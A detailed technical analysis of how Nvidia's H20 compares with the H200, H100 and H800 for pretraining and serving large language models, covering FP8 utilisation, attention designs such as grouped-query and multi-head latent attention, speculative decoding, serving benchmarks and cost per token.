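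DeepSeek's H800s each achieved 340 TFLOP/s in pretraining, which is more than the H20's FP8 peak of 296 TFLOP/s. At the 89% of peak that Liu measured for FP8 arithmetic on H20s, replacing one H800 would take 1.3 H20s, assuming they spent all their time on matrix multiplication.

However, 340 TFLOP/s is only 17% of the H800's FP8 peak, so the replacement ratio depends heavily on what share of its own peak an H20 would reach. Replacing one H800 would take 6.7 H20s at 17% of peak, 2.9 at 40%, and 1.9 at 60%.

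The lower ratios are possible in principle but hard to achieve. DeepSeek did the main matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention and some other steps in more precise formats, which the H20 calculates at half its FP8 rate or less. A much larger H20 cluster would also have the problems of scale described above. The H800's slow NVLink probably slowed DeepSeek's training, so an H200 should do somewhat better than 340 TFLOP/s and take more H20s to replace. The H100s in the Megatron Core test have full-speed NVLink but reached only 19% of their FP8 peak, so faster links alone don't fix low utilization.

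FP8 could therefore narrow the gap between the H20 and the H200, but there is no known FP8 pretraining result for H20s that would show by how much.

### Which models were pretrained on which chips

IFP found in December 2025 that developers had trained most of the recently published frontier models on Hopper chips with the full arithmetic rate. According to its report, the American company xAI's Colossus cluster had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer chips in June 2025. At 40% utilisation in BF16, those 200,000 Hopper chips could complete 10^26 FLOPs in about 15 days.

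The table shows three large models whose developers published enough to estimate the arithmetic with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOPs | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | H100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | H800 |
| Ling-Plus | 28.8 billion | 9 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | Five types, one of which matches the H20 |

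Some published projects that trained only on H200s are much smaller. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 25,000 H200-hours for the main phase of continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model further on new text. That phase covered 974 billion tokens and used about 1% as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3.

No frontier model is publicly known to have been pretrained on H20s. This is weak evidence about what Chinese companies have done, because many developers don't name their chips. Jin and colleagues, for example, describe training a 200-billion-parameter model for several months on more than 10,000 GPUs, but don't name the GPU.

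Ling-Plus is the nearest documented case. *Every FLOP Counts* lists the five types of chip used to train the Ling models as devices A to E, ordered from most to least available. Device E has a peak of 147 TFLOP/s, 96 GB of memory and support for FP8, which matches the H20 almost exactly. Device D, with 989 TFLOP/s and 80 GB, matches the H100 or H800. Because device E was the least available, it may have done only a small part of the training.

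The Ling team also estimated that training on 1 trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on "a lower-specification hardware system", a saving of 20%. At the paper's hourly price of 27.5 yuan, 6.35 million yuan would pay for about 231,000 hours on device D, which implies 208 TFLOP/s per chip, or 21% of its peak.

If the cheaper system consisted only of device E, at 5.64 yuan an hour, the second figure would buy about 901,000 hours. Each chip would then average 53 TFLOP/s, or 36% of its peak, and 3.9 of them would replace one device D. That would fit the evidence that weaker chips achieve higher utilisation. But the cheaper system could equally have used device A, B or C, which don't support FP8 and have different prices and speeds. The saving also depends on Ant's prices, at which device D costs almost five times as much per hour as device E.

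Using several kinds of chip caused problems. The Ling team had to move training between clusters in different places, where some of the software it needed was missing or behaved differently. Small differences in rounding between chips accumulated over a long run and could noticeably change the results.

Ant later trained Ling-1T, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses 51 billion per token. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the company trained its Ling 2.0 models, including Ling-1T, entirely in FP8. Of the five chips in the earlier paper, only devices D and E can calculate in that format, so Ant probably used chips like those or newer ones. The use of FP8 doesn't establish whether Ant used H20s, but if it used them for much of the work, Ling-1T would be the largest known model pretrained on them.

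## Why the H20 suits some models' token generation and not others'

Engineers often describe decode as limited by memory bandwidth. If so, the H20 should generate tokens nearly as fast as the H200, because it has almost as much bandwidth, even though it is slower at pretraining. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) describes decode as having such low arithmetic intensity that recent Nvidia chips reach only a few percent of their peak arithmetic rate.

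How well the H20 suits a model's token generation depends mainly on the model's attention, the part that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. By the estimates below, the H200 does the attention work of token generation 1.2 times as fast as the H20 for Alibaba's Qwen3 MoE, but 6.7 times as fast for DeepSeek-V3.

### What a decode step reads and computes

A larger batch raises the arithmetic intensity of the weights, as shown earlier, but not that of attention. Each conversation has its own KV cache, so doubling the batch doubles both the bytes of cache the chip reads and the arithmetic it does on them.

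Longer conversations don't change the intensity either, but they make attention a larger share of the work. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues calculate in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) that when a conversation is a million tokens long, Qwen3.5-397B has to read 15 GB of cache for every new token. That is close to the size of the 17 billion weights the model uses per token.

Attention layers have many *heads*, which pick out different relations between tokens. For each new token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. It multiplies the query by the key of every earlier token to get a score, then uses the scores to take a weighted sum of those tokens' values. Each stored number is therefore used in one multiplication and one addition for each head that uses it. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, so the intensity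 is 2 FLOPs per byte in FP8 and 1 in BF16, far below any chip's ridge point.

### Grouped-query and latent attention

In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still does its own arithmetic, but the chip reads the shared set only once. In Qwen3 MoE, 16 heads share each set, so the cache is one-sixteenth the size it would be with multi-head attention, and the intensity is 16 times higher. In FP8, the intensity is 32 FLOPs per byte, still below the H20's ridge point of 74.

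DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* (MLA) compresses the cache much further. For each token, every layer stores a list of 512 numbers, called the latent, and 64 more that encode the token's position. Storing separate keys and values for each of DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads would take about 33,000 numbers instead of 576.

A head could recover its keys by multiplying every stored latent by an expansion matrix, but repeating this at each step would take far too much arithmetic. The chip can get the same score by moving the matrix to the other side:

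query · (matrix × latent) = (transposed matrix × query) · latent

The chip transforms the new token's query once and compares the result directly with the stored latents. For the values, it adds up the weighted latents first and expands only the total.

This saves memory but makes each comparison longer. With expanded keys and values, a head would do 320 multiplications per earlier token, 192 for the score and 128 for the sum. With latents, it does 576 for the score and 512 for the sum, 3.4 times as many in total. All 128 heads use the same 576 stored numbers, so the intensity in FP8 is 128 × 1,088 × 2 / 576, or about 484 FLOPs per byte. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on faster software for MLA, gives about 242 for BF16. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* counts 576 multiplications for each step, so its FP8 figure is 512.

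On an H20, DeepSeek-V3's attention is limited by compute, because its arithmetic intensity is about seven times the chip's ridge point. Ho and colleagues describe attention as memory-bound at any batch size, which is a reasonable assumption for the Blackwell chip they analyse but does not hold here. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) found in simulations that MLA helps most on hardware with limited bandwidth, whereas the H20 has ample bandwidth and too little compute.

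### Four models on the two chips

According to the Step-3 paper, DeepSeek-V3's attention needs 1.47 × 10^11 FLOPs and reads 2.88 × 10^8 bytes of cache to generate one token at a context of 8,192 tokens. On an H20, the arithmetic takes 0.50 ms and the reading only 0.07 ms, so the memory is idle most of the time. On an H200, the arithmetic takes 0.074 ms and the reading 0.060 ms.

Qwen3 MoE needs 2.52 × 10^10 FLOPs and reads 7.89 × 10^8 bytes. The reading takes 0.20 ms on the H20 and 0.16 ms on the H200, longer than the arithmetic on either chip. The table also includes StepFun's own model, Step-3, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which uses MLA with half as many heads as DeepSeek-V3.

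| Attention only, 8K context | Intensity (FLOPs per byte) | H20 (ms) | H200 (ms) | H200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MoE | 32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| Step-3 | 128 | 0.11 | 0.053 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.060 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 512 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 6.7 |

Qwen3 MoE reads 2.7 times as much cache as DeepSeek-V3, yet its attention is 2.5 times as fast on an H20. On an H200, DeepSeek-V3's attention is faster.

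Qwen3 MoE also does about 4.2 × 10^10 FLOPs per token outside the core of attention, mostly multiplications by weights. If the batch is large enough to make that work compute-bound on both chips, it adds 0.14 ms per token on the H20 and 0.02 ms on the H200. The H200's speed advantage for the whole token then rises from 1.2 times to about 1.8 times. At a context of 32,000 tokens it falls to about 1.4 times, because attention takes a larger share of the time. The H20 therefore compares best on models with grouped-query attention that serve long conversations or small batches.

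### Cost per token

A slower chip can be the better choice if it is cheap enough. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* assumes rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. At those prices, arithmetic on the H20 costs 2.7 times as much as on the H800, but reading memory costs a third as much. The table gives the cost of generating a million tokens at these prices if both chips ran at their full rated speeds.

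| Cost per million tokens ($) | H20, 8K context | H800, 8K context | H20, 32K context | H800, 32K context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MoE | 0.075 | 0.143 | 0.206 | 0.535 |
| Step-3 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.154 | 0.191 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.496 | 0.211 |

The H20 is the cheapest chip in the paper for Qwen3 MoE, and the H800 is the cheapest for DeepSeek-V3. Running attention on H20s and the other layers on H800s reduces the cost at 8K to $0.062 for Qwen3 MoE and $0.055 for Step-3. It doesn't help DeepSeek-V3, because the H800 is cheaper for both attention and the other layers.

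The H200 reads memory 1.4 times as fast as the H800, so it competes better with the H20 on Qwen3 MoE. On the same assumptions, it would match the H20's cost at 8K if it rented for about $1.46 an hour. The H200 prices given earlier, $1.22 to $2.05, fall on both sides of that figure. For DeepSeek-V3, the H200 would be cheaper than the H20 at any price below about $5.35 an hour.

These costs are theoretical, and StepFun's measurements are less favourable to the H20. StepFun timed one attention layer of each model on four GPUs with a batch of 256. The layer included the multiplications by weights before and after attention.

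| Time per attention layer (µs) | H20, 8K | H800, 8K | H20, 32K | H800, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 MoE | 812 | 382 | 3,042 | 1,391 |
| Step-3 | 438 | 281 | 1,452 | 791 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,252 | 372 | 4,817 | 1,125 |

DeepSeek-V3 loses the most speed on the H20, as expected. Qwen3 MoE should have run slightly faster on the H20 than on the H800, which has less bandwidth, but it took more than twice as long on the H20.

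Padding probably explains part of this. In Qwen3 MoE, only 16 heads share each set of keys. If the software pads them to the matrix instruction's 64 rows, the arithmetic per byte rises from 16 to 64 in BF16, the format used in the test. That is above the H20's BF16 ridge point of 37 but far below the H800's 295, so the H20 would take about 1.5 times as long.

At StepFun's prices, the H20 is still the cheaper chip for Qwen3 MoE's attention even with the measured times, but at 8K it saves only about 15%, compared with 60% in theory.

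Padding also slows DeepSeek's models when an operator splits them across chips. Dege, Luo and colleagues (*FlashMLA-ETAP*, 2025) ran attention for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, on H20s. Dividing 128 heads among eight chips leaves each chip with 16 heads to fill 64 rows, so at most a quarter of the arithmetic is useful. They swapped the two sides of the multiplication so that the thousands of cached tokens filled the rows instead. At a context of 64,000 tokens and a batch of 16, this ran 2.78 times as fast as FlashMLA, DeepSeek's own software. Attention took about 30% of a decode step at 16,000 tokens, so the same speed-up at that length would shorten the whole step by about a fifth.

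### Designing attention for the chip

DeepSeek-V3's attention suits the H800 unusually well. Its BF16 intensity of 242 is just below the chip's ridge point of 295, so it uses most of the arithmetic rate and nearly all of the bandwidth. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) infers that DeepSeek chose the number of heads for this reason. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, agrees and calls the number "inappropriate for other hardware". GLM-5's developers reduced the number of heads by a third and made each one wider, which kept the training arithmetic the same but reduced the arithmetic in decode.

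StepFun went further with Step-3, in which 64 heads share one key and one value of 256 numbers each. The cache stores 512 numbers per token in each layer, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 576, but Step-3's attention needs only 22% as much arithmetic. Its arithmetic intensity of 128 is still above the H20's ridge point, but close to the ridge points of Nvidia's older A800 (156) and Huawei's Ascend 910B (175).

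*GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) presents a form of latent attention that can run in two ways with the same weights. Each of DeepSeek's 128 heads has its own expansion matrices, while GQLA's heads share them in groups of 16. The chip can either store the small latent and do the extra arithmetic, as in MLA, or expand the latent into eight sets of keys and values, store those, and run ordinary grouped-query attention. The outputs are identical apart from rounding. On a single chip, expanding the latent makes the cache 4.4 times as large but cuts the arithmetic intensity in BF16 from 242 to 16.

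Which method is faster depends on the chip. In tests of attention alone on one GPU with a context of 8,192 tokens, the compressed method was 3.5 times as fast as the expanded one on an H800. On an H20-141GB, the expanded method was 2.1 times as fast as the compressed one.

Meng and Pan did not test an H200, but under the roofline model the compressed method would be about 3.8 times as fast as the expanded method on that chip. If each chip used its faster method, the H200 would do this attention 3.8 times as fast as an H20-141GB. If both used the compressed method, it would be 6.7 times as fast. The expanded method therefore makes up a good part of the H20's disadvantage on DeepSeek's design, but the H200 would still be much faster.

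When a model is split across chips, every chip needs a full copy of the latents, which takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. The eight expanded sets, however, divide evenly among eight chips, so each chip stores only 640 bytes.

Meng and Pan served a converted version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on eight H20-141GBs with prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. At equal batch sizes, the expanded method produced 22–35% more tokens per second than the compressed one. With 16,000-token prompts, it produced 193 tokens per second, compared with 143 for the compressed method. The smaller cache also left room for a batch of 72 instead of 40, which raised throughput to 215 tokens per second, 50% more than the compressed method.

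Some of that gain may come from inefficient software for the compressed method. In tests of attention alone on an H20-141GB, the compressed method ran at the same speed with 16 heads per chip as with 64, which is the pattern padding would produce. With 16 heads, the expanded method was 7.8 times as fast, although the roofline model predicts only 1.8 times. Software like that of Dege and colleagues might close much of the difference.

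Converting an existing model also reduces its quality. The converted DeepSeek model kept its average accuracy of 77.8% on eight tests, but its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05. Training with shared matrices from the start may avoid this. In Meng and Pan's pretraining experiments, models with eight heads per group had almost the same training loss as models with standard MLA, though the converted DeepSeek model used larger groups of 16.

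The method can also vary within a batch. When many conversations begin with the same text, such as an operator's instructions, the chip can read that part of the cache once for all of them. The intensity then rises with the batch size, and the expanded form needs less arithmetic, which becomes an advantage. *TyphoonMLA* (2025) uses the expanded form for shared text and the compressed form for the rest, and reports up to 3.2 times the attention throughput for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

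### Speculative decoding and 4-bit storage

In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model, or an extra layer of the main model, predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together. The chip reads the cache once to check all the predicted tokens, so checking two positions at a time doubles the arithmetic intensity of attention. This helps only if the chip has unused computing capacity.

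Meng and Pan measured how many positions per second attention could process on one GPU. Checking two positions at a time instead of one raised the compressed method's speed by 4% on an H800 and 14% on an H20-141GB. It raised the expanded method's speed by 98% on the H800 and 44% on the H20-141GB. An H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H800 but more bandwidth, so it should gain less than the H800 with the compressed method and about as much with the expanded one.

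The arithmetic for multiplying by the weights also grows with the number of guesses. On an H20, these multiplications are already compute-bound at moderate batch sizes, so checking wrong guesses takes extra time. GLM-5's developers report that, with four speculative steps, their model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens per check and DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 2.55. Checking at least four positions to gain 2.76 tokens takes at least 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token as generating without speculation. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* predicts significant gains from the technique for Step-3 on every chip it considers except the H20.

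As with the 4-bit weights discussed earlier, storing numbers in 4 bits reduces memory traffic but doesn't make Hopper's arithmetic faster.

A 4-bit cache would raise Qwen3 MoE's intensity from 32 to 64, still below the H20's ridge point, so its attention could run almost twice as fast on either chip. DeepSeek-V3's attention would not run faster on either, because its FP8 intensity is already above both ridge points. The smaller cache would let an H20 hold more conversations, but each would still need as much arithmetic.

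### Sparse attention

Newer models reduce the work by attending to only some of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small indexer that scores every earlier token and selects the 2,048 most relevant ones for full attention. At a context of 8,192 tokens, the model therefore does a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's main attention work. On an H20, that part would take about 0.12 ms instead of 0.50 ms. The H200 would still be 6.7 times as fast at it, because the selected tokens go through MLA as before.

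The indexer reads a short key for every earlier token, so it takes up a larger share of the time as the context grows. Meng and Fang (2026) found in *DoSA* that, with prompts of about a million tokens, the indexer accounted for 91% of GPU time in prefill for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 73% for GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5. Its share in decode may differ.

An indexer's heads all use the same keys, so its intensity in FP8 is about twice the number of heads. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 64 indexer heads, which gives about 128 FLOPs per byte, and GLM-5.2 has 32, which gives about 64. The H200 would therefore run DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer about 2.1 times as fast as the H20 and GLM-5.2's 1.2 times as fast. In very long conversations, where the indexer dominates attention, DeepSeek-V3.2 should suit the H20 much better than DeepSeek-V3 does.

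Sparse attention spread quickly, but not to every model. Ho and colleagues' survey of models in August 2026 includes two large ones, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, that still read their whole cache in some layers. Qwen3.8-Max uses grouped-query attention with 16 heads per set, the same ratio as Qwen3 MoE, so its attention should suit the H20 equally well. Kimi K3 uses MLA.

DeepSeek's later designs reduce memory use more than arithmetic. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and use each merged entry as both key and value for all heads. At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 10% as much cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that also shares cache entries between layers and stores the main cache in FP4. These changes save work on any chip, but the H20 benefits less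 from the memory savings when arithmetic limits its speed.

Sparse attention can also waste bandwidth, because the selected tokens are scattered through memory. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) measured this on an H200 during decode and found that a simple implementation left much of the memory bandwidth unused. An H20 would make the same scattered reads, so it would probably also fall short of its rated 4.0 TB/s on these models.

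## Serving models: what has been measured on each chip

Patel and colleagues reported in November 2023, before the H20 had gone into mass production, that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Their figure is close to the H20's 19% lead in memory bandwidth, so they probably assumed that bandwidth alone would determine the speed.

BestHub, a site that reposts technical articles, reports a small test in which a single H20 ran Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model, 1.1 times as fast as an H100, averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length. The H20 was slower at prefill and faster at decode. The test used 16-bit weights and a batch of 16. That batch size favored the H20 because it is well below the 37 tokens at which the chip becomes compute-bound.

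Commercial services run larger batches, often on DeepSeek models, whose multi-head latent attention needs a lot of arithmetic. In the published comparison closest to these conditions, an H100 generated about three times as many tokens as an H20.

### DeepSeek-R1 on H20s

Zhang and colleagues describe how Ant Group served DeepSeek-R1 on 96 GB H20s in September 2025, using SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Prefill ran on single servers of eight chips and decode on pairs of servers. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a prefill server processed 16,500 input tokens per second and a decode server generated 5,700 output tokens per second.

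The decode figure depends on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. Ant offers three service levels with different limits on the wait for the first token and the time per token after that.

| Service level | Limit for first token (s) | Limit per later token (ms) | Conversations per chip | Output tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 1 | 30 | 12 | 423 | 35 |
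| Pro | 1.5 | 50 | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Base | 2 | 70 | 48 | 714 | 15 |

The 5,700 tokens per server come from eight chips at the Base level. Increasing the load from 32 to 48 conversations per chip raised throughput by only 6% and made each user wait 42% longer for a token. If bandwidth were the limit, the extra conversations would have added little delay.

The roofline model predicts this slowdown. Ant spreads the experts over 16 chips, and speculative decoding makes the model check two positions per conversation at each step. With 48 conversations per chip, the 16 chips process 1,536 positions per step, an average of 48 per expert. An H20 becomes compute-bound at 37 positions per expert and an H200 at 206, so an H200 would still have had spare compute in the experts.

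Guessing further ahead helped only when the chips were lightly loaded. Checking four positions instead of two raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one conversation per chip, but cut throughput from 675 to 554 with 32 conversations, because the chips used scarce arithmetic capacity on wrong guesses.

### The same design on H100s and H800s

In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the SGLang team reports serving DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, on 96 H100s. A server of eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill or generated 22,300 output tokens per second in decode. Those figures are 3.2 and 3.9 times Ant's.

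Differences between the tests account for some of the gap. The SGLang team's prompts were 2,000 tokens long, about half the length of Ant's, and each chip handled 256 conversations. Users waited 2–5 seconds for the first token and about 100 ms for each later one, which was too slow for any of Ant's service levels.

The team also ran a decode test with settings closer to Ant's and compared the results with DeepSeek's published figures for its own H800s. In the table, the time per token is the number of conversations divided by the throughput.

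| Chip and test | Context (tokens) | Conversations per chip | Time per token (ms) | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Ant, Base level | 4,096 or more | 48 | 67 | 714 |
| H100, SGLang team | 2,000 | 256 | 92 | 2,785 |
| H100, SGLang team, simulated speculative decoding | 4,000 | 128 | 59 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's profiling test | 4,096 | 128 | 55 | 2,325 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,989 | – | – | 1,850 |

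At similar context lengths and speeds per user, the H100 generated 3.0 times as many tokens as the H20, and the H800 generated 3.3 times as many. These ratios are better estimates of the chips' own effect than 3.9, but they are still rough because the SGLang team only simulated speculative decoding, by slowing down attention and assuming that 70% of guesses were right, while Ant actually used it.

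The chip also limits which software techniques an operator can use. The SGLang team split each batch in two so that the chips could calculate on one half while exchanging data for the other. This raised decode throughput by 25.5% at 256 conversations per chip but reduced it at 32. Zhang and colleagues rejected the technique because it helps only at batch sizes of about 64 or more, where an H20 can't meet Ant's latency limits.

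In prefill, the H100's advantage over the H20 is well below the 6.7-fold gap that their peak compute rates would suggest. With 4,096-token prompts, each of the SGLang team's H100 servers processed 50,302 tokens per second, three times Ant's figure for the H20. As in pretraining, the slower chip came closer to its peak. At two FLOPs per token for each of the 37 billion parameters in use, each of Ant's H20s sustained about 153 TFLOP/s, or 52% of its FP8 peak, while each H100 sustained about 465 TFLOP/s, or 24%.

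### H200 results

The best multi-server H200 figure for this family of models comes from vLLM, another open-source serving project, which reported in December 2025 that a cluster sustained 2,200 tokens per second per H200. Earlier tests had reached about 1,500, and the project attributes the increase to better software. vLLM gives no context length or speed per user for the 2,200 figure, so it can't be compared exactly with Ant's 714. An H200 should be able to exceed the H100 results above, because it has the same arithmetic rate and better memory.

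SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* measures throughput at fixed speeds per user, in FP8, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. One H200 handles 1,388 tokens per second when each user receives 30 per second, 982 at 50 and 249 at 100. The highest throughput in any configuration was 2,965 tokens per second. These totals include both input and output, so only about a ninth of the tokens are output.

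One of Ant's H20s processes about 2,060 input tokens per second in prefill, or generates 423 output tokens per second at the Max level. A perfectly balanced service with eight input tokens for every output token would therefore handle about 1,440 tokens per second per H20. Oddly, this is slightly more than SemiAnalysis' comparable figure of 1,388 per H200 at a similar speed per user.

This can't be due to the chips themselves, because the H200 equals or exceeds the H20 in arithmetic, memory and NVLink speed. Ant's prompts were half as long, its engineers had tuned the software for one model on one chip, and they tested prefill and decode separately. Artificial Analysis (2025) also measured a lower rate on H200s. In June 2025, a server of eight H200s peaked at about 3,250 output tokens per second on R1, while Ant's H20 servers, which ran only decode, generated 5,700.

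Throughput on the same chip also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200*, an H200 handles 422 tokens per second, input and output combined, when prompts and answers are both 1,000 tokens long and each user receives 59 tokens per second. That total is less than half the one for long prompts at 50 tokens per second per user, but it includes about twice as many output tokens.

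### Both chips on one model

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, comes closest to a controlled comparison of the H20 and H200. The researchers measured how fast a one-trillion-parameter Moonshot model ran and used those measurements to calculate the throughput of different clusters. Prompts averaged 27,000 tokens, answers were 1,024 tokens, and each user had to receive 40 tokens per second.

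For prefill, 32 H200s could handle 2.45 requests per second and 72 H20s could handle 2.11, so each H200 did the work of about 2.6 H20s. The ratio is far below 6.7 partly because some of the prefill time does not depend on arithmetic. On eight H200s, a 1,000-token prompt took 0.44 seconds and an 8,000-token prompt took only 0.72. The paper does not test decode on H200s.

Replacing 32 of the 96 H20s in a cluster with H200s raised total throughput by 54% and halved the average wait for the first token, from 4.44 to 2.22 seconds. This required sending only prompts longer than about 19,400 tokens to the H200s. When the H200s did all the prefill and the H20s all the decode, the gain was only 16%, because prefill couldn't keep up with decode.

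### One user or many: DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In August 2026, engineers from Ant and the SGLang community published results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* describes running prefill on 96 GB H20s and decode on H20-141GBs. After reading the prompt, a prefill chip can pass on the conversation's KV cache, while a decode chip has to hold the cache until the answer is complete. Four prefill servers read a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds.

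A single server of eight H20-141GBs generated up to 271 tokens per second for one user. The engineers compare this with a published 383.7 tokens per second on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and its FP4 arithmetic rate is 45.6 times the H20's FP8 rate. The B300 figure came from a separate test, so the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

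Measuring single-user speed makes the H20 look better than it is, because the chips spend most of the time reading weights and passing data to each other, which leaves arithmetic capacity idle. The H200 has the same memory bandwidth as the H20-141GB, so it would probably not be much faster in this test.

Speculative decoding also benefits from the idle capacity. On two servers, the model generated 38–39 tokens per second for one user without it and 148–174 with it. In the single-server test, the model checked seven guessed tokens at a time.

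Each chip generates far more tokens when it serves many users at once. Eight chips generating 271 tokens per second for one user produce 34 each. In a 16-chip service with 32 conversations per chip and 4,000-token prompts, each H20-141GB generated 760 tokens per second, 22 times as many, and each user received 24. Doubling the conversations per chip from one to two raised throughput by 69%, but doubling them from 16 to 32 raised it by only 30%. With more arithmetic capacity, throughput would probably have kept rising for longer, although communication between chips also takes time.

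Software changes raised the busy service's throughput to 2.2 times its starting level. On 32 H20-141GBs, each handling 32 conversations, the starting version generated 320 tokens per second per chip. Better speculative decoding raised that to 592, and a final version with 4-bit expert weights and a more compact cache reached 703.

Other Chinese engineers are still finding large gains on the H20. According to LMSYS's *HPC-Ops × SGLang* (2026), Tencent's new attention software runs on average 2.25 times as fast on an H20 as the better of two widely used alternatives. On H200s, the software raised the output of a whole service by 3.7–5.9%, a smaller gain partly because attention is only part of the work. Tencent Technical Engineering's *How DeepSeek Achieved 15,800+ Tokens/s* reports that separating prefill from decode raised throughput on 16 H20s by 30–40% when users received 20–25 tokens per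 second.

The available H200 results for V4-Pro are lower than Ant's H20 results. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* reports 311 tokens per second per H200, counting both input and output, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens and each user receiving 26 tokens per second. Ant's prefill and decode rates for the H20 combine to about 560 for an equal mix of input and output. Ant used longer prompts and tested each stage separately, but its specialised software probably accounts for much of the difference. The same techniques should speed up an H200.

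The workload can change the figure even more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives 5,534 tokens per second per H200, and 87 per user, for recorded sessions of AI agents. Agents repeatedly send the model much the same history, so the service can reuse its cache for that text, which probably explains most of the increase.

### Memory capacity

Memory capacity sets the minimum number of servers a model needs, regardless of chip speed. DeepSeek-R1's weights take about 671 GB in FP8, so they don't fit on a server with eight H100s or H800s, which has 640 GB. They do fit on a server with eight 96 GB H20s, which has 768 GB, but that leaves only about 97 GB for caches and working data. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which leaves about 457 GB.

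The software guides differ on whether one server of H20s is enough to serve DeepSeek-V3. vLLM includes an example that runs the model on one server of either H200s or H20s. SGLang's guide recommends one server of H200s, or two servers of H20s, H100s or H800s. For 4-bit weights, it recommends four H200s or eight H20s.

Needing a second server can reduce throughput. In SemiAnalysis's R1 comparison, again with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, the H200 handled 2.4 times as many tokens per second as the H100 when each user received 45 tokens per second, and 4.9 times as many when each received 97. As in Nvidia's Llama 2 test, memory capacity probably explains much of the gap. In a different language-model test, *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found the H200 only 10% faster than the H100, at 2,418 tokens per second against 2,191.

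SemiAnalysis' ratios need some caution. For services that run prefill and decode on separate chips, it divides some results by the number of chips in only one group. The H200 figures in this comparison are also higher than those on its H200 page.

For V4-Pro, even 4-bit weights would take about 800 GB, more than eight 96 GB H20s can hold. One server of H20-141GBs can hold the model but can serve only one million-token conversation at a time. Two servers can serve four. In the high-throughput arrangement, 16 chips can hold 32 such conversations and 32 chips can hold 128. Capacity quadruples when the number of chips doubles because each chip stores a smaller share of the experts, which leaves more room for caches.

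These limits should be about the same for H200s, which have as much memory as the H20-141GB.

### Cost and power per token

Published figures don't allow a fair cost comparison because the tests differ too much and the prices come from different markets. The table combines the decode results above with the most relevant prices and leaves out the cost of prefill.

| Chip and test | Output tokens per second per chip | Price per chip-hour | Source of price | Cost per million output tokens |
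|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Ant, Base level | 714 | $0.80 | *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* | $0.31 |
| H20, Ant, Max level | 423 | $0.80 | *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* | $0.53 |
| H100, SGLang team, 4,000-token context | 2,172 | $2.00 | Implied by LMSYS | $0.26 |
| H200, vLLM | 2,200 | $1.22–2.05 | SemiAnalysis | $0.15–0.26 |

LMSYS puts the cost of its faster H100 test at $0.20 per million output tokens, which works out to $2 an hour for each decode chip. At these prices, decode costs about 20% more on the H20 than on the H100 in the most similar tests. StepFun calculates a much larger gap for DeepSeek-V3, with a theoretical cost on the H20 2.4 times that on the H800. The H20 would need to rent for about $0.66 an hour to match the H100 on cost, and $0.40–0.67 to match the H200.

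The H200's rental prices may not apply in China, where the chip is scarce. *Prefill-as-a-Service* gives indirect evidence of prices there. It reports that adding H200s raised throughput by 54% for the same number of chips but by only about 15% for the same money, which implies that Moonshot valued one H200 at about two H20s. At that ratio, prefill costs roughly a quarter less on the H200, because one H200 does as much prefill as 2.6 H20s.

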